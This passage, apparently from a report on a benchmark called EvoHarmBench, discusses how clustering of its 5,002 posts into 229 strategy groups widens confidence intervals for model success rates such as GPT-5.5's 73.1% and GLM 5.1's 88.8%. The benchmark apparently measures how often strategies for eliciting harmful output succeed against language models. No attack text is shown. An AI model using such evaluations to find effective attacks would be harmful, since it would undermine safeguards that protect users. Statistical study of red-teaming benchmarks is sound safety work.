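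Confidence intervals for EvoHarmBench would also have needed to account for the clustering of its posts. If the 5,002 posts were independent, GPT-5.5's rate of 73.1% would be accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points. But all the posts in a cluster share one strategy, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If every cluster succeeded or failed as a whole, the test would amount to 229 trials, one per cluster, and the margin would be nearly 6 points. On either calculation, the three lowest success rates, 73.0%, 73.1% and 73.2%, are indistinguishable, and GLM 5.1's 88.8% is clearly higher.
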